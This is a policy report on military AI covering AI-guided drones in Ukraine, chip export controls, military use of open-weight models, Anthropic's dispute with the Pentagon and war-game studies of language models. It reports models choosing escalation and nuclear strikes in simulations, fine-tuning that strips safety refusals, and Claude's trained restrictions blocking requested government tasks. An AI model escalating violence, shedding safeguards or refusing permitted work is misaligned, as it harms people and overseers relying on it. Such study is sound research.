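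Governments also pass the technology to one another. The United States paid for the 33,000 guidance kits, and a company based there makes the Hornet, a munition with a range of over 200 kilometres. Ukraine used AI guidance in most of its Hornet strikes, a source told Janes. In July 2026, Ukraine issued its first export licence for finished combat drones, to the US Army. It is also giving British companies access to battlefield data for developing AI drones, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). This data may be more valuable than the drones, because a recognition model needs new images to keep up with the enemy's decoys and camouflage.

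Each side can copy the drones it captures. CSIS found that an adversary can reproduce a drone's hardware within weeks but needs much longer to reconstruct encrypted software. Ukrainian companies therefore encrypt their programs, and one widely used guidance system requires a PIN before each mission, which prevents captors from using it. The Russian drones in Zaporizhzhia lacked this encryption, and some landed intact.

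### Armed groups and smaller wars

In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) doubt that civil wars, proxy wars and other non-great-power conflicts matter much less for catastrophic risk than a war between great powers, partly because groups can carry methods from one war to another. Fighting in a war teaches people how to use drones under fire, evade countermeasures and fit drones into existing tactics, which they cannot learn from manuals and downloads.

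Kempkey and colleagues' main example is Mexico, where cartels carried out only five drone attacks in 2020. They carried out 107 the next year and 233 the year after that, then 260 in just the first six months of 2023. These figures cover drone attacks in general, not AI-guided ones specifically. People linked to cartels have reportedly joined Ukraine's International Legion, a unit for foreign volunteers, to learn to fly FPV drones. Most of the recorded growth came before those reports, so Ukraine can't explain it. More importantly, the paper concludes that so far human skill has spread, but not AI knowledge.

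The same distinction matters in Sudan, where both the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces use drones. Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states involved in that war, so the fighters have several possible sources of better weapons. But a remote pilot or programmed coordinates can guide a drone to a Sudanese city, so a strike alone is not evidence of onboard AI. However, Robin Geiss, the head of UNIDIR, said in October 2026 that armed groups already use AI for planning, carrying out operations and logistics.

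Lack of skill may explain only part of why armed groups haven't adopted AI guidance faster, because the guidance reduces the skill a pilot needs. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use it in 30 minutes to a day. Engineering is a more lasting obstacle, since fitting a kit to a new type of drone can take up to a month, and someone has to retrain the model when the targets change. A group with a foreign sponsor could receive the finished product and skip most of this work.

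A limited supply of chips restricts the size of an attack more than it restricts who can get AI-guided drones. A cartel can buy fifty chips far more easily than an army can buy 500,000, and fifty drones may be enough for the cartel.

AI guidance is most valuable against an enemy with jammers, as the Ukrainian hit rates show. A gang attacking a village or police station that has no jammer can often do well enough with an ordinary drone and a practised pilot. So AI guidance may be spreading slowly more because defences are weak than because they are strong. If police forces and small armies buy jammers to stop ordinary drones, their enemies will have more reason to buy guidance modules.

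Kempkey and colleagues estimate the harm from catastrophic terrorism by multiplying the number of attempts by the success rate and the severity of each success. They judge that methods from war zones will probably raise the success rate but are unlikely to increase the number of attempts. For example, if lock-on guidance raised the hit rate of a group launching 100 drones a year from 15% to 75%, the group would hit 75 targets instead of 15, even if it were no more intent on violence. Kempkey and colleagues predict only the direction of change, not its size, and they assume that capable AI will reach such groups.

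### Would large swarms be weapons of mass destruction?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell, among others, has argued that drones that hunt people without supervision would be weapons of mass destruction, because a few people could launch a million of them. In 1948, a United Nations commission defined such weapons as nuclear, radiological and lethal chemical or biological weapons, and any future weapon with a comparable destructive effect. Under that definition, the argument depends on how many people a swarm could kill.

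Ukrainian data allow a rough estimate of the casualties drones could cause. Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces reported killing or wounding 50,289 soldiers in 435,700 strike missions in autumn 2026, or one for nearly every nine missions. At that rate, 10,000 drones would cause about 1,150 casualties, and causing 100,000 would take some 870,000 drones. An attack on a city could be several times deadlier per drone, because civilians there are easier to hit than dispersed soldiers in trenches and some of the Ukrainian missions were aimed at equipment. But even at five times the Ukrainian rate, 10,000 drones would kill or wound fewer than 6,000 people. The bomb that the United States dropped on Hiroshima killed at least 70,000. Chemical weapons also count as weapons of mass destruction, though, and the worst chemical attack on a town, at Halabja in Iraq in 1988, killed up to about 5,000.

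A very large swarm could thus be comparable to a chemical attack but hardly to a nuclear one. No one is known to have such a swarm. A lock-on drone still needs a pilot until shortly before impact, so 10,000 simultaneous attacks would need roughly 10,000 pilots. Full autonomy would remove that limit. Strictly speaking, the drones in a swarm must also coordinate with one another, and current examples of such swarms are small. A British test swarm had eight quadcopters, and a person had to authorise its simulated attack, according to Izvestia.kiev.ua's *Україна допомогла Британії створити перший бойовий рій дронів на штучному інтелекті*.

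Thousands of drones could kill a great many people even without coordinating, if each searched for a person on its own. The claim is exaggerated for the drones of 2026, but it becomes more plausible as fewer people are needed to launch them. Russell's argument is about scalability, and it seems right on that point.

### Chip controls and manufacturers' duties

Western governments restrict exports of advanced electronics to Russia, but the chips still get there. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence found an Nvidia Jetson Orin module in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Markings on the module showed that it was made in March 2025, when sweeping restrictions were already in force. Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia but acknowledges that resellers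 offer it widely, and says it cannot track every device after sale. US officials named China and Hong Kong as the main transit points for restricted technology, and Ukrainian authorities estimate that about 60% of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

Controls can still raise prices, but the cost-per-hit example suggests they would have to raise them a lot. If smuggling added $600 to the price of the AI-guided drone, each hit would cost $1,600, less than half the cost per hit of an ordinary drone flown by a typical pilot. The AI-guided drone would have to cost more than $2,500, over four times its original price, before guidance stopped saving money. Limits on quantity might do more against a state that needs hundreds of thousands of modules a year, because it has trouble hiding its purchases, but a militia that needs fifty can get them from almost any electronics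 shop.

Manufacturers could reasonably be required to identify the final user of bulk orders. This would inconvenience few students, since they buy one or two modules while a drone factory buys thousands. Resellers could split their orders to avoid the rule, and manufacturers would then need serial numbers to identify those resellers. Ukrainian investigators already publish the markings on components they recover. If chip companies had to match those markings to their sales records and cut off resellers whose stock repeatedly turned up in weapons, they could at least close known supply routes. These measures would do little about open-source software, which has no serial numbers or sellers to trace.

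Drone manufacturers can also encrypt their software and require a code before each mission, as some Ukrainian companies do. These precautions protect a military advantage as well as hinder misuse, so companies have their own reason to take them. They work against thieves and people who capture drones, but not against a government that gives a militia both the drones and the codes.

### Defence against drones

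Jamming used to be the cheapest defence against drones, but AI guidance has made it less reliable. Jamming may also send a drone bound for a power station into a block of flats. Serhii Beskrestnov, a technology adviser to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, says that the newer drones over Kyiv now strike wherever they happen to be when they are knocked off target (Stanovych, 2026, *Russian drones knocked off target over Kyiv*).

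Shooting down a drone stops it whether or not it has AI. Ukraine makes interceptor drones, and Ukrinform's *New Ukrainian drone system automates 95% of Shahed interceptions* describes one in which the operator selects the target and authorises the attack, and the system does the rest. Precise mass therefore helps defenders too, but the advantage shifts quickly. Meduza's *Why Russia's jet-powered 'Geran' drones are so hard to shoot down* (2026) attributes part of the difficulty in defending Kyiv to the Russian drones' jet engines, which make them much faster than the propeller-driven models. Zelenskyy said in September 2026 that Ukraine was shooting down only 57% of the jet-powered ones. At that rate, if Russia launched all 3,000 that it can make in a month, about 1,290 would get through.

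Few armed groups can make jet drones, so interceptors, nets and guns should work better against these groups than against Russia. But a rural police force that faces two drone attacks a year probably can't justify the cost of these defences, even though a city under constant attack from a neighbouring state can.

### Limits on attacking people

Another proposal would prohibit autonomous drones from selecting people as targets but allow them to attack objects such as tanks. The Red Cross and human rights groups oppose AI weapons without human control, partly because software would have to judge who is a civilian. Some recognition systems in Ukraine already have "infantry" as a category, but a soldier and a farmer can look similar from above. The ban would also cover swarms that select people as targets, which are the kind Russell fears most.

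A rule limited to anti-personnel targeting would not have covered the attack in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone was searching for a propane tank. It also would not cover attacks on battle tanks and trucks, even though they have people inside. Such a rule therefore has to come with others about where autonomous drones may operate and which objects they may attack.

There are two serious objections to stricter limits. The first is that a weapon that can recognise a civilian and turn away might be safer than an ordinary artillery shell, which can do neither. This would be a good argument for software that could only cancel attacks, but it is much weaker for software that starts them. The second comes from Azhnyuk, who told NPR that Ukraine would lose if Russia let machines decide in microseconds while Ukraine waited minutes or hours for a person to decide. Ukraine's defence ministry says, however,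 that a human still decides on every strike. Ukraine's lock-on drones have most of the advantage against jamming while leaving that decision to a person.

Inspectors would find it hard to verify a limit on drones that choose their own targets. A drone that waits for a pilot to choose a target can look the same as one that chooses for itself, since the difference may be a software update. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could tell only because the drones had no antennas and the module was unencrypted. Encryption keeps the enemy from learning from a captured drone, but it would also hide a violation from inspectors.

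States have debated rules of this kind for years in talks on autonomous weapons, but cartels and militias do not take part in those talks. UNIDIR planned to launch a forum on military AI on 22 October 2026, along with an initiative on misuse by armed groups and another to write voluntary guidelines for industry. Such guidelines are unlikely to stop a reseller who is already breaking export law. ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026) notes that Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. All five major nuclear powers have helped fund the UNIDIR centre behind these projects. Their support could be useful, because some of the centre's government funders also supply drones, parts or training for foreign wars and could attach conditions to those supplies.

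## Commercial AI models turned to military use

Companies train large AI models, such as those behind chatbots, mainly for civilian customers, but armed forces use them too. How easily they can do so depends largely on how the developer releases the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, or trained parameters, and so lose control over who uses them. Others keep the weights on their own computers and only let customers send requests, which gives the developer some control but makes customers dependent on it. In 2026 that dependence led to a court battle between Anthropic and the US Defense Department.

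### Llama in Chinese and American hands

The best-known case of a military adapting a published model is ChatBIT, which six Chinese researchers described in a paper in June 2024. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that two of the researchers' three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA). The researchers started from Llama 2 13B, a language model with 13 billion weights that the American company Meta had published, and trained it further to answer questions on military subjects. They wanted ChatBIT to process intelligence and inform operational decisions. They reported that it outperformed some models that were roughly 90% as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but they did not define performance or say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service.

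Meta's licence prohibited military use, espionage and weapons development, and its director of public policy told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorised. But Meta could do little to enforce the licence, because that requires detecting a violation and being able to stop it. Llama 2 13B takes up 26 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so it fits on a cheap memory stick. An army can run it on a computer with no internet connection, where Meta can't see the questions and has no account to close. A Chinese court is unlikely to order the PLA to delete its copies. Outsiders learned about ChatBIT only because its makers wrote about it. By contrast, a company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut off a customer.

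The extra training that produced ChatBIT, called fine-tuning, slightly adjusts a finished model's weights until its answers resemble a set of new examples. An army could supply 10,000 field reports with a good summary of each, and the model would pick up the army's abbreviations and preferred format. This takes a tiny fraction of the computing power used for the original training, because the model can already process and produce text. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's refusals, since the developer created those by adjusting the same weights. In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Joe Biden named the removal of safeguards as a substantial security risk.

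Fine-tuning is less effective at adding knowledge. ChatBIT's makers used 100,000 military dialogue records, which would total only 50 million words even if each had 500. Developers train large models on trillions of word fragments. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the records "a drop in the ocean" and doubted that they had added much capability. She was probably right about ChatBIT, but the comparison understates what the researchers gained, because Meta had already paid for the training on trillions of word fragments.

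In the month of the Reuters report, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that US defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. One contractor, Scale AI, was fine-tuning it to plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities. Meta later extended the permission to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and in September 2025 to five more allies, as well as NATO and European Union institutions. *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (Kaplan, 2025) explains that published models suit armed forces because they can be fine-tuned on secret data and run on devices in the field without sending anything to an AI company. The earlier ban on military use had presumably restrained American contractors, who have reason to obey licences, more than it restrained the PLA.

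### Chinese models in Chinese military tenders

The PLA now needs Llama less because Chinese companies publish strong models of their own. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* calls them "unavoidable in the global competitive AI landscape". Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders in 2025 that involved models from the start-up DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Qwen, a model from the e-commerce group Alibaba (Taipei Times, 2025). Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of such notices over six months, on a procurement platform that posts about 25,000 notices a day.

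In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick reviewed thousands of AI-related procurement documents for CSET. One unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Other requests were for DeepSeek models to control a group of unmanned vehicles, support training in cyber operations and help with "psychological attack". In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls, for research with a Qwen model and a DeepSeek model of 70 billion weights. DeepSeek built the 70-billion-weight version of its R1 model on Meta's Llama. If the laboratory meant that version, Meta's work had again reached the PLA, this time through another company's product.

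A tender shows what a unit hopes to buy, but not whether the product works or whether soldiers use it. Some Chinese military experts have warned that one compact DeepSeek model sometimes proposed over-aggressive target assignments, according to the Jamestown Foundation. McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that public documents can't reveal the scale of adoption. Their narrower conclusion, that the PLA benefits when China's civilian AI companies improve, seems sound.

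### Who gains from open models

Published weights also help people protect themselves. A hospital that is not allowed to send patient records to a foreign company can run an open model on its own computers, and a small software project can use one to look for flaws in its code. Poorer states gain a technology they could not afford to develop, and can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. No foreign supplier can switch off a copy they have downloaded. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* says that many states lack the expertise to participate meaningfully in talks on military AI. Open models at least let researchers in those states examine the technology directly.

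Restrictions can cause conflict too. Boulanin and colleagues warn that states that feel left behind may respond with trade measures or destabilising weapons programmes. When the United States limited China's access to AI chips, China responded in part with a UN resolution critical of export controls. But Boulanin and colleagues consider it just as plausible that openness will empower armies and malicious groups in disruptive ways.

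Not all of these benefits require the newest model. A ministry can translate documents with last year's, but an attacker gains most from a model that can do something defenders haven't prepared for. Poorer states may also be the least able to repair their systems when such a model appears. It therefore seems reasonable to publish most models but delay those with a large new capacity for harm.

### Claude Mythos and the head start for defenders

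Anthropic imposed a delay of this kind in April 2026, when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of a leap in its hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. The ability is easy to repurpose because a military cyber unit can exploit the same flaws that a repair team wants to fix.

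Finding a flaw is a different skill from exploiting it. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI examined the public evidence and found that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, but that there was a real jump in the ability to exploit them, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. If other developers stayed on the previous trend, they would catch up by about November 2026. The restriction could therefore gain some time, but not much.

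On 9 June Anthropic launched a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The chosen organisations thus had access to this class of model about two months before the public. How much that helped depends on how fast maintainers fix flaws in their software. In November, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* described a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4%.

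The wider figures also suggest that repair is the bottleneck. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports over 100,000 new flaws by mid-November, a surge that VulnCheck attributes mostly to AI. Attackers still exploit about 1.4% of recorded flaws, so the number they exploit may have doubled, from under 700 in 2025 to about 1,400 in 2026.

On 5 December 2026 the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* disclosed a potentially more serious development: while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum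 computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027.

Secrecy gives defenders time here as well, but if two companies found such weaknesses independently, a third probably will too. Telling one government first also has a strategic drawback, because that government can protect its own networks early and could in principle use the knowledge to read other states' messages. No public evidence suggests that the United States has used it this way, but its rivals cannot rule it out.

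### Personal data inside commercial models

Debates about model release mostly concern cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that the focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons has obscured a danger much closer to what armies already do, namely that commercial models link civilians' personal data to military surveillance and target lists. Developers train general-purpose models on this data, which they collect from the internet or buy from data brokers. Information gathered to sell advertisements can also help an intelligence service find people.

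They argue that the usual controls do not break this link. Keeping the weights secret is not enough, because outsiders can recover some training data from a model's responses alone. American rules restrict the sale of bulk personal data to rival states, but do not cover models trained on that data. Biden's executive order required reports on models whose training used more than 10^26 calculations, but almost no model had reached that threshold in 2024, and no one can tell from the amount of computing whose data a model contains.

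Khlaaf and colleagues make a stronger case about the gap in the rules than about the harm so far. Their main precedent is Israel's targeting software in Gaza, including Lavender, but they concede that none of it was a general-purpose model. Their examples of general-purpose models in targeting are mostly proposals, such as a contractor's advertisement for software that writes targeting reports from public sources. In a closer example, someone experimented with connecting Meta's smart glasses to a face-recognition service and a language model to identify strangers and their jobs. However, the face-recognition service found the web pages about each stranger, and the language model only interpreted them.

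That experiment points to a distinction between what a model has memorised and what it can do with data someone gives it. An intelligence service's phone records are far more complete and recent than anything a chatbot has memorised. If developers removed personal data from training sets, as Khlaaf and colleagues want, models would leak less, but a service could still ask a model to search its own files for suspects. Their proposal to limit what data agencies can collect and buy would do more to prevent this. They also want the data and labour behind every military AI system to be traceable, and want governments to assess whether armies could build models without commercial sources. Such models might be safer, but an army that built one would lose much of the savings that make commercial AI attractive.

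### The case for putting mass-casualty weapons first

Those who worry most about biological and chemical weapons can reply that the worst outcome matters more than the most common one. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, write that AI is reducing the talent, materials and time needed to create potent threats. They cite early signs that it could help create pathogens capable of causing a pandemic. They accept that AI does not yet seem to let small groups threaten the survival of a society, but suspect this only reflects the current state of the technology.

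Suppose, for illustration, that AI raises the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills ten million people by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 10,000 expected deaths a year, which could justify giving biological weapons top priority even if no attack ever happens. If the increase is only 0.001 points, the figure falls to 100. The disagreement is largely about this probability. Boulanin and colleagues report that AI researchers tend to be very worried that models make knowledge of biological weapons easier to get, while biosecurity specialists stress that an attacker also needs intent, money and practical capability. States that ran biological weapons programmes in the past found such weapons neither easy nor cheap to make.

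Boulanin and colleagues also asked a small group of experts from government, academia, civil society and industry to rate their concern about AI misuse from 0 to 5. One category, political misuse, covered surveillance, deception and persuasion.

| Area of misuse | Gave the top score | Average score | Called generative AI "game-changing" | Chose it as a primary concern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 14 of 15 | 4.9 | 8 of 15 | 10 |
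| Cyberattacks | 9 of 15 | 4.4 | 9 of 14 | 6 |
| Physical attacks | 1 of 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 11 | 5 |

The ratings give Khlaaf and colleagues some support, but the experts may have been thinking more of faked election videos than of surveillance. "Physical attacks" is also a broad category that includes both drone strikes and pandemics. Fifteen invited experts cannot represent a whole field. Even the lowest average rating is well above the middle of the scale.

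Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at Google DeepMind, has argued that companies can and should tackle immediate and speculative risks at the same time. Their tools, however, work better against some risks than others. A filter can block questions about pathogens from every user, but it is less suited to preventing surveillance, because the user asking for help may work for a government that is paying for the model.

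### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department was about whether a supplier can refuse a military customer. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company told a court that the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. In September 2025 the department demanded to use the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

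In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, Anthropic's chief executive defended the limit on weapons by arguing that AI cannot yet match the judgement of trained troops and that the necessary guardrails do not exist. He also said that, as far as the company knew, the two exceptions had not slowed the military's use of Claude. Anthropic added that operational decisions belonged to the military and that the company's own limits concerned only broad areas of use.

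The department replied that once it buys a technology, it must be free to use it for any lawful purpose, without a vendor choosing which ones. Officials also feared that a defence system that relied on Claude might fail when they needed it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports a court's finding that restrictions trained into Claude had stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. The two sides had also argued over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas operation.

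Both positions have merit. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but they have no such power over a software company. A company that thinks its product is too unreliable to kill people without supervision has good reason not to sell it for that purpose, and the department could buy from someone else. The harder question was whether the government could do more than switch suppliers.

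On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* notes that the government had historically reserved this label for foreign adversaries, and that the designation required military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic.

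OpenAI announced an agreement for the Pentagon's classified network the same night. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the deal also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). OpenAI's published terms tie the limits on monitoring Americans to existing law, which may help explain why the department accepted them. Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies* (2026) reported that by May, seven companies had agreements to supply AI for classified systems.

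The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that she found no sign that the department genuinely feared sabotage. Anthropic had no hidden access to models on national security systems, and days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed compelling the company to supply its technology.

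On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. The ruling lets the department keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

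In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to it.

An army that relies on a commercial model also relies on whatever behaviour the company has trained into it. The army can reduce this dependence by using several suppliers, or by running open models that it can fine-tune itself. Both options also make it easier to get around a supplier's objections. If the September ruling stands, a contractor that refuses a term could lose its other defence business as well. But the government also depends on its suppliers. Lin noted that the government had kept discussing the use of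 Mythos with the company it called a security risk.

### Company rules, training and export controls

Usage policies work best when the company runs the model. Several large developers told Boulanin and colleagues that technical safeguards and monitoring had helped them detect or quickly stop many forms of misuse. They also admitted that filters often block harmless requests and that they cannot foresee every abuse. OpenAI, for instance, prepared for people to misuse an early model for malware and political propaganda, but then found them using it for spam promoting a dubious medical product. Generous and colleagues call such guardrails "notoriously brittle". A company can also change its policy as its business changes, as Meta did when it allowed American military use.

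Most large AI companies have also published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they respond. The frameworks prioritise misuse for influence operations, cyberattacks or weapons, so much of their protection does not apply to an army that stays within its contract. Their thresholds are also vague. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that it is hard to define when a model "significantly" helps someone make a biological weapon.

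Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies setting these thresholds. They contrast this practice with the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped to found modern risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of 100 deaths a year per million people, and thought that experts should estimate risks while society decided which ones to accept. Khlaaf and West are persuasive about who should decide, but a similar limit would be difficult to set for a language model in a targeting cell. Engineers can estimate from past records how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, but they have no comparable record for the model.

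Training in responsible innovation is meant to reach people while they are still deciding what to build or publish. The *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025), from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), is a guide for AI practitioners. A roboticist with a new algorithm for controlling drone swarms might learn to consult a university review board before posting the code publicly. Researchers can also publish selectively. The scientists who used AI to design toxic molecules described the general logic of their experiment but left out the details.

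Such training is cheap and should prevent some careless releases, but Boulanin and colleagues found that few science and engineering courses include it and that universities do not reward academics for caution. Small companies often have nobody to do the work. Training also cannot stop a developer who understands the military use and wants the contract.

Governments can impose binding rules on companies. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and simplifies licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely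 exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

The exemption is sensible because customs officers can seize a smuggled drone chip but cannot recall a file that thousands of people have copied. With this exemption, the controls could still delay the spread of a powerful unpublished model if officials examine its capabilities during licensing, but they would not stop a foreign army from fine-tuning a Chinese model that it downloaded in 2025.

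## War games in which AI models make crisis decisions

In a war game, players act as governments or commanders in an invented crisis, and an umpire works out the consequences of their choices. Armed forces use such games to study events that are too rare or dangerous to observe. In July 2023 Bloomberg reported that the US Defense Department was testing how well five large language models could plan in a simulated conflict. Researchers have since had models play war games to see what advice they might give a leader who consulted them in a crisis.

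### Eight nations over fourteen days

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a war game that later researchers have copied and criticised. In each game, copies of a single language model ran eight fictional nations, named after colours and loosely based on real countries. Red, for instance, wanted more territory and did not accept Pink's independence. On each of 14 simulated days, every copy wrote out its reasoning and then picked from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to nuclear attack. A separate model summarised the consequences for the next day. The researchers tested five models, running ten games with each from three starting points (a neutral situation, an invasion and a cyberattack), for a total of 150 games.

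To measure escalation, the researchers sorted the actions into six classes and gave each class a score: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violent escalation and 60 for nuclear escalation. The scores follow the formula 2^x − 4, where x is the class number from 1 to 6, so the gap between one score and the next doubles at each step. The researchers added up the scores of each nation's actions, then averaged the totals across the eight nations.

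No model significantly de-escalated over the two weeks from any starting point, and all of them built up their armed forces. In the neutral games, GPT-3.5's average escalation score more than doubled, from 10.15 to 26.02. Some scores rose by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted the jumps. Nuclear strikes made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's actions in the neutral games, while GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched none. The rate was about 7% for GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the extra training to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once justified a nuclear attack with the words "We have it! Let's use it."

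Each game contained hundreds of actions, so a rate of 0.2% meant that GPT-3.5 averaged 1.2 nuclear strikes per neutral game. A few games may account for most of these strikes.

Because the score adds up actions, a model that takes many mildly hostile actions can outscore one that takes a few terrible ones. GPT-4 averaged 9.78 in the neutral games with no violent acts, while Llama 2 averaged only 4.44, although its nations carried out about six violent attacks per game and occasionally a nuclear one. The counts of violent and nuclear acts are therefore more informative than the score. All five models are long outdated, so even the counts are weak evidence about current systems.

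### Models compared with human experts

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) had people and models play the same game, whereas Rivera and colleagues had no human players. The 214 human players had backgrounds in the armed forces, government, intelligence or academia, and formed 48 teams. Each team advised a US president during a confrontation with Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. They then learned that the president had used it regardless of their advice and that it had misfired, causing Chinese casualties, and they had to plan what to do next. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each played by simulating a whole team.

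The models were more aggressive than the people in some ways and less aggressive in others. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o, so the newer models resembled people less. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than people to use the AI weapon, but only to help with targeting. All three models were also more likely to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. The difference was larger in the second move. Human teams that had chosen de-escalation in the first move turned aggressive in the second 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o, although the human figure could be off by about 15 points.

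The models also reached their decisions differently. Simulated advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when instructed to debate, which Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony". Describing every adviser as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, did not significantly change the models' choices. A general staff that used such a model to rehearse a rival cabinet's debate would get much the same opinion from each simulated adviser.

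The human teams' results are not entirely reassuring either. Whether teams heard that the AI weapon was accurate or inaccurate had no significant effect on their choices, and neither did whether they heard that the crew was well trained or not. The three models in this comparison are outdated, and none of the 2026 studies described below included human players.

### Nuclear crises with newer models

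Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led one of two nuclear-armed superpowers based on the Cold War rivals. Every turn, both players announced what they intended to do, truthfully or not, and secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The player who chose the more escalatory action usually gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear-level actions also carried a 5 to 15% risk of an accident that made the action one to three steps more escalatory, and only the player who had the accident knew that it was accidental.

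Payne reports that players used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The true figure may be lower, because the count appears to include every action ranked at or above a limited nuclear strike, and two of those actions are only threats against cities. Claude reached this level in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated a lesser choice by GPT-5.2. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear moves, and no model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

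*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) found much lower rates of nuclear use. The researchers gave 151 expert-written scenarios to eight American and Chinese models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, a model had to choose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never chose it. Nuclear threats were more common, at 8 to 22% of answers depending on the model. When the researchers asked a model the same crisis question five times, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases the model chose a nuclear option in some runs but not in others.

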